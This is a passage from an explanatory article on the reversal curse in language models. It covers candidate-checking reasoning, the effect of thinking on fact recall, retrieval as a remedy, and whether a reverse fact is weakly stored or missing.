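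The researchers suspect that this tendency comes from pretraining text. In a sample of English Wikipedia sentences that mention a person by name, 76.9% had a person's name as the grammatical subject. Length is a less likely cause, because the pattern remained when they gave people names about as long as the descriptions. If they are right, text order affects both which entries a model stores and where it starts retrieval. However, they didn't test this directly by training a model on text in which a person's name usually isn't the subject.

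WikiProfile's facts are well suited to this kind of recall. The source comes first in the article and is often its title, so the forward entry usually starts from a name.

### Proposing candidates and checking them

A model can use facts stored from name to description to answer a reverse question that comes without answer options, if it generates its own candidates. It generates a name, retrieves the facts stored under that name, compares them with the question, and tries another name if they don't match. This is a slow way to do the Bayes calculation that a single forward pass doesn't perform.

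Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, tested this on facts whose order they controlled. They trained Gemini 2.5 Flash in three stages:

1. They fine-tuned it on Berglund and colleagues' invented people. For 60 of the 120 people, the text always put the name before the description. They also trained it to produce names from the dataset at random, so that it could propose any of them.
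2. A second model, which had the correct answers, wrote a few examples of reasoning that proposed and checked people one by one. Gemini 2.5 Flash trained on these.
3. Reinforcement learning rewarded it for correct answers, including answers to reverse queries about 30 of the 60 name-first people. The test used the other 30.

One test question asked for the record-breaking free-diver who swam with the mythical Kraken. The model went through more than 20 other people, including an architect, a hoverboard racer and a mystery writer, before it reached Dominic Mullins, whose description matched. It then checked several more people, including another free-diver, and answered "Dominic Mullins". At every step, the model recalled a description from a name, the same order as in the training text.

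After ordinary fine-tuning, the model failed completely, even with 16 attempts per question. Reasoning clearly improved its results, and more attempts improved them further. But its accuracy on a single attempt stayed low, and it did much better when the facts were in its prompt.

A rough formula shows why reasoning isn't enough. Let c be the probability that the model's list includes the right person, and v the probability that it then recalls the description correctly and notices the match. Its chance of success, apart from lucky guesses, is about

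c · v

If the model lists 30 of the 120 people at random and v is 90%, it succeeds 22.5% of the time. Recall was also unreliable in the Kraken example, where the model credited two people with unearthing the same ancient city, although each description in the dataset belongs to one person. Chaudhry and colleagues say the model is limited both by having to produce the right name and by checks that are often wrong.

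In the real world, there are far more than 120 possible people, so the question has to narrow the search. If asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is, a model might start with celebrities, because few people ask about the parents of someone unknown. A question about an obscure person would narrow the search much less.

The same study tested reversals on a dataset of invented categories. For some reversals, the model could also reach the answer through a chain of other facts. The researchers call the rest strict reversals, and thinking helped much less with these. The benefit of thinking carried over to a second set of categories on which the model had no reasoning training, but adding model-written inferences to the training text for the first set gave no benefit on the second. On strict reversals in the second set, thinking beat the added text but did far worse than putting the facts in the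 prompt.

### What thinking does in current models

GPT-5's larger gain on reverse questions could come from checking candidates, but *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* infers that thinking helps a model find a stored fact that the question alone doesn't bring up. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the model encoded but didn't otherwise know, and less than 20% of the facts it didn't encode. The models also became more consistent, so the gain didn't come only from more varied answers.

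If the model used thinking to check candidate answers, its success would depend on encoding in much the same way. To confirm that Love and Money is the right band, the model has to recall the band's bassist, and the encoding test measures whether that forward fact is stored. This dependence therefore can't show that thinking retrieves a stored reverse fact.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied why thinking helps models answer simple factual questions in *Thinking to Recall*. Models' written reasoning tends to list possible answers and recall related facts. The researchers extracted a short list of the recalled facts and removed statements that gave away the answer. With this list and thinking switched off, Gemini-2.5-Flash recovered most of the benefit of thinking. However, reasoning that contained an invented fact was more likely to end in a wrong answer.

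Some of the benefit of reasoning doesn't depend on what the model writes. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the reasoning with "Let me think", repeated to the same length, and accuracy on one set of questions was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without thinking. The extra tokens give the network more computation before it answers, though they stopped helping beyond a certain length.

No one appears to have tried the repeated sentence on WikiProfile's reverse questions. The model couldn't write down a list of candidates in this test, so a smaller gap between directions would suggest that it can reach the reverse answer with extra computation alone. The model might still work through a few candidates internally, but a long search would be harder.

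Prompting a model to reason isn't always enough to retrieve a reverse fact. Thinking didn't narrow the gap between directions in the Gemma-3 models, which weren't specially trained to think. Larger Gemma models were more likely to answer a question correctly at least once in eight attempts, but less likely to answer it correctly consistently. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that step-by-step reasoning didn't help models name people from their biographies. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that, by default, even models trained to reason don't reason about stored facts as well as they can, and proposes using reinforcement learning to teach them to do so.

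### Putting past examples back in the prompt

Another remedy is to retrieve the original training text. A search for "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" finds a sentence containing her name whether the name comes first or last, and the model can then reverse the fact once it is in the prompt. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen and colleagues tested the best case, in which retrieval always finds at least one relevant example. During both training and testing, they put earlier training examples, some of them irrelevant, in front of each new one.

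A small transformer with retrieval reversed held-out facts very accurately, while the same model without retrieval scored near zero. Retrieving only irrelevant examples didn't help much, so the benefit came from the examples' content.

The model also had to learn how to use the retrieved text. It practiced reversing facts in context on training documents that stated a fact in both directions. Without those documents, accuracy on the held-out reverses was only about 12%, even with the right example in the prompt. Retrieval also helped less on a dataset of categories written in more natural text, probably because its documents offered little of this practice.

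Lampinen and colleagues chose the relevant example themselves, which avoided the difficult problem of finding it. Retrieval is a practical way around the reversal curse, but its success doesn't show whether the reverse fact is in the weights, because the model takes the answer from the retrieved text.

### A weak entry or a blank one

Repeated attempts without thinking are a better test of whether a reverse entry exists, because they neither list the options nor give the model room to check candidates. If a model gives the right answer with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in n attempts is

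1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model had a 10% chance of recalling the reverse fact on each attempt, it would give at least one correct answer in 16 attempts 81% of the time. Random guessing among 120 names would succeed about 12% of the time. In the experiment by Chaudhry and colleagues, 16 attempts gave no improvement after ordinary fine-tuning, which suggests that the model kept repeating the same wrong names. Berglund and colleagues' comparison of probabilities also found no sign of a weak link. The evidence therefore favours the view that when a model has learned a fact in only one order, the reverse fact is missing rather than hard to retrieve.

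Current models probably fail on some Wikipedia facts because the reverse is missing and on others because it is hard to retrieve. If the training text gives a fact in reverse only a few times, the model may have a weak entry that thinking can help it use, so "recall problem" is a fair description. If the text never gives the reverse, thinking may work only by going through forward entries. A model that answers correctly in both directions may still have two separate entries rather than a single shared fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues found signs of this in models that had learned both directions.

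WikiProfile's data on rare facts could help separate these cases. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5% of facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages and 99.5% from the most-viewed fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 63.3% of the encoded facts from the least-viewed pages and 84.6% from the most-viewed. If text order explains the reversal curse, the gap between direct and reverse questions should be larger for rare facts, because they are less likely to appear in both orders. The published results don't test this, since they break recall down by popularity and by direction separately.

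A controlled experiment would be more conclusive. Researchers could teach one of today's leading models new facts in a single order, then compare its repeated attempts without thinking, its multiple-choice answers, and its answers with thinking. The newest models in the WikiProfile study are GPT-5.2 and the Gemini 3 series, and no published study appears to have run this comparison on anything newer.
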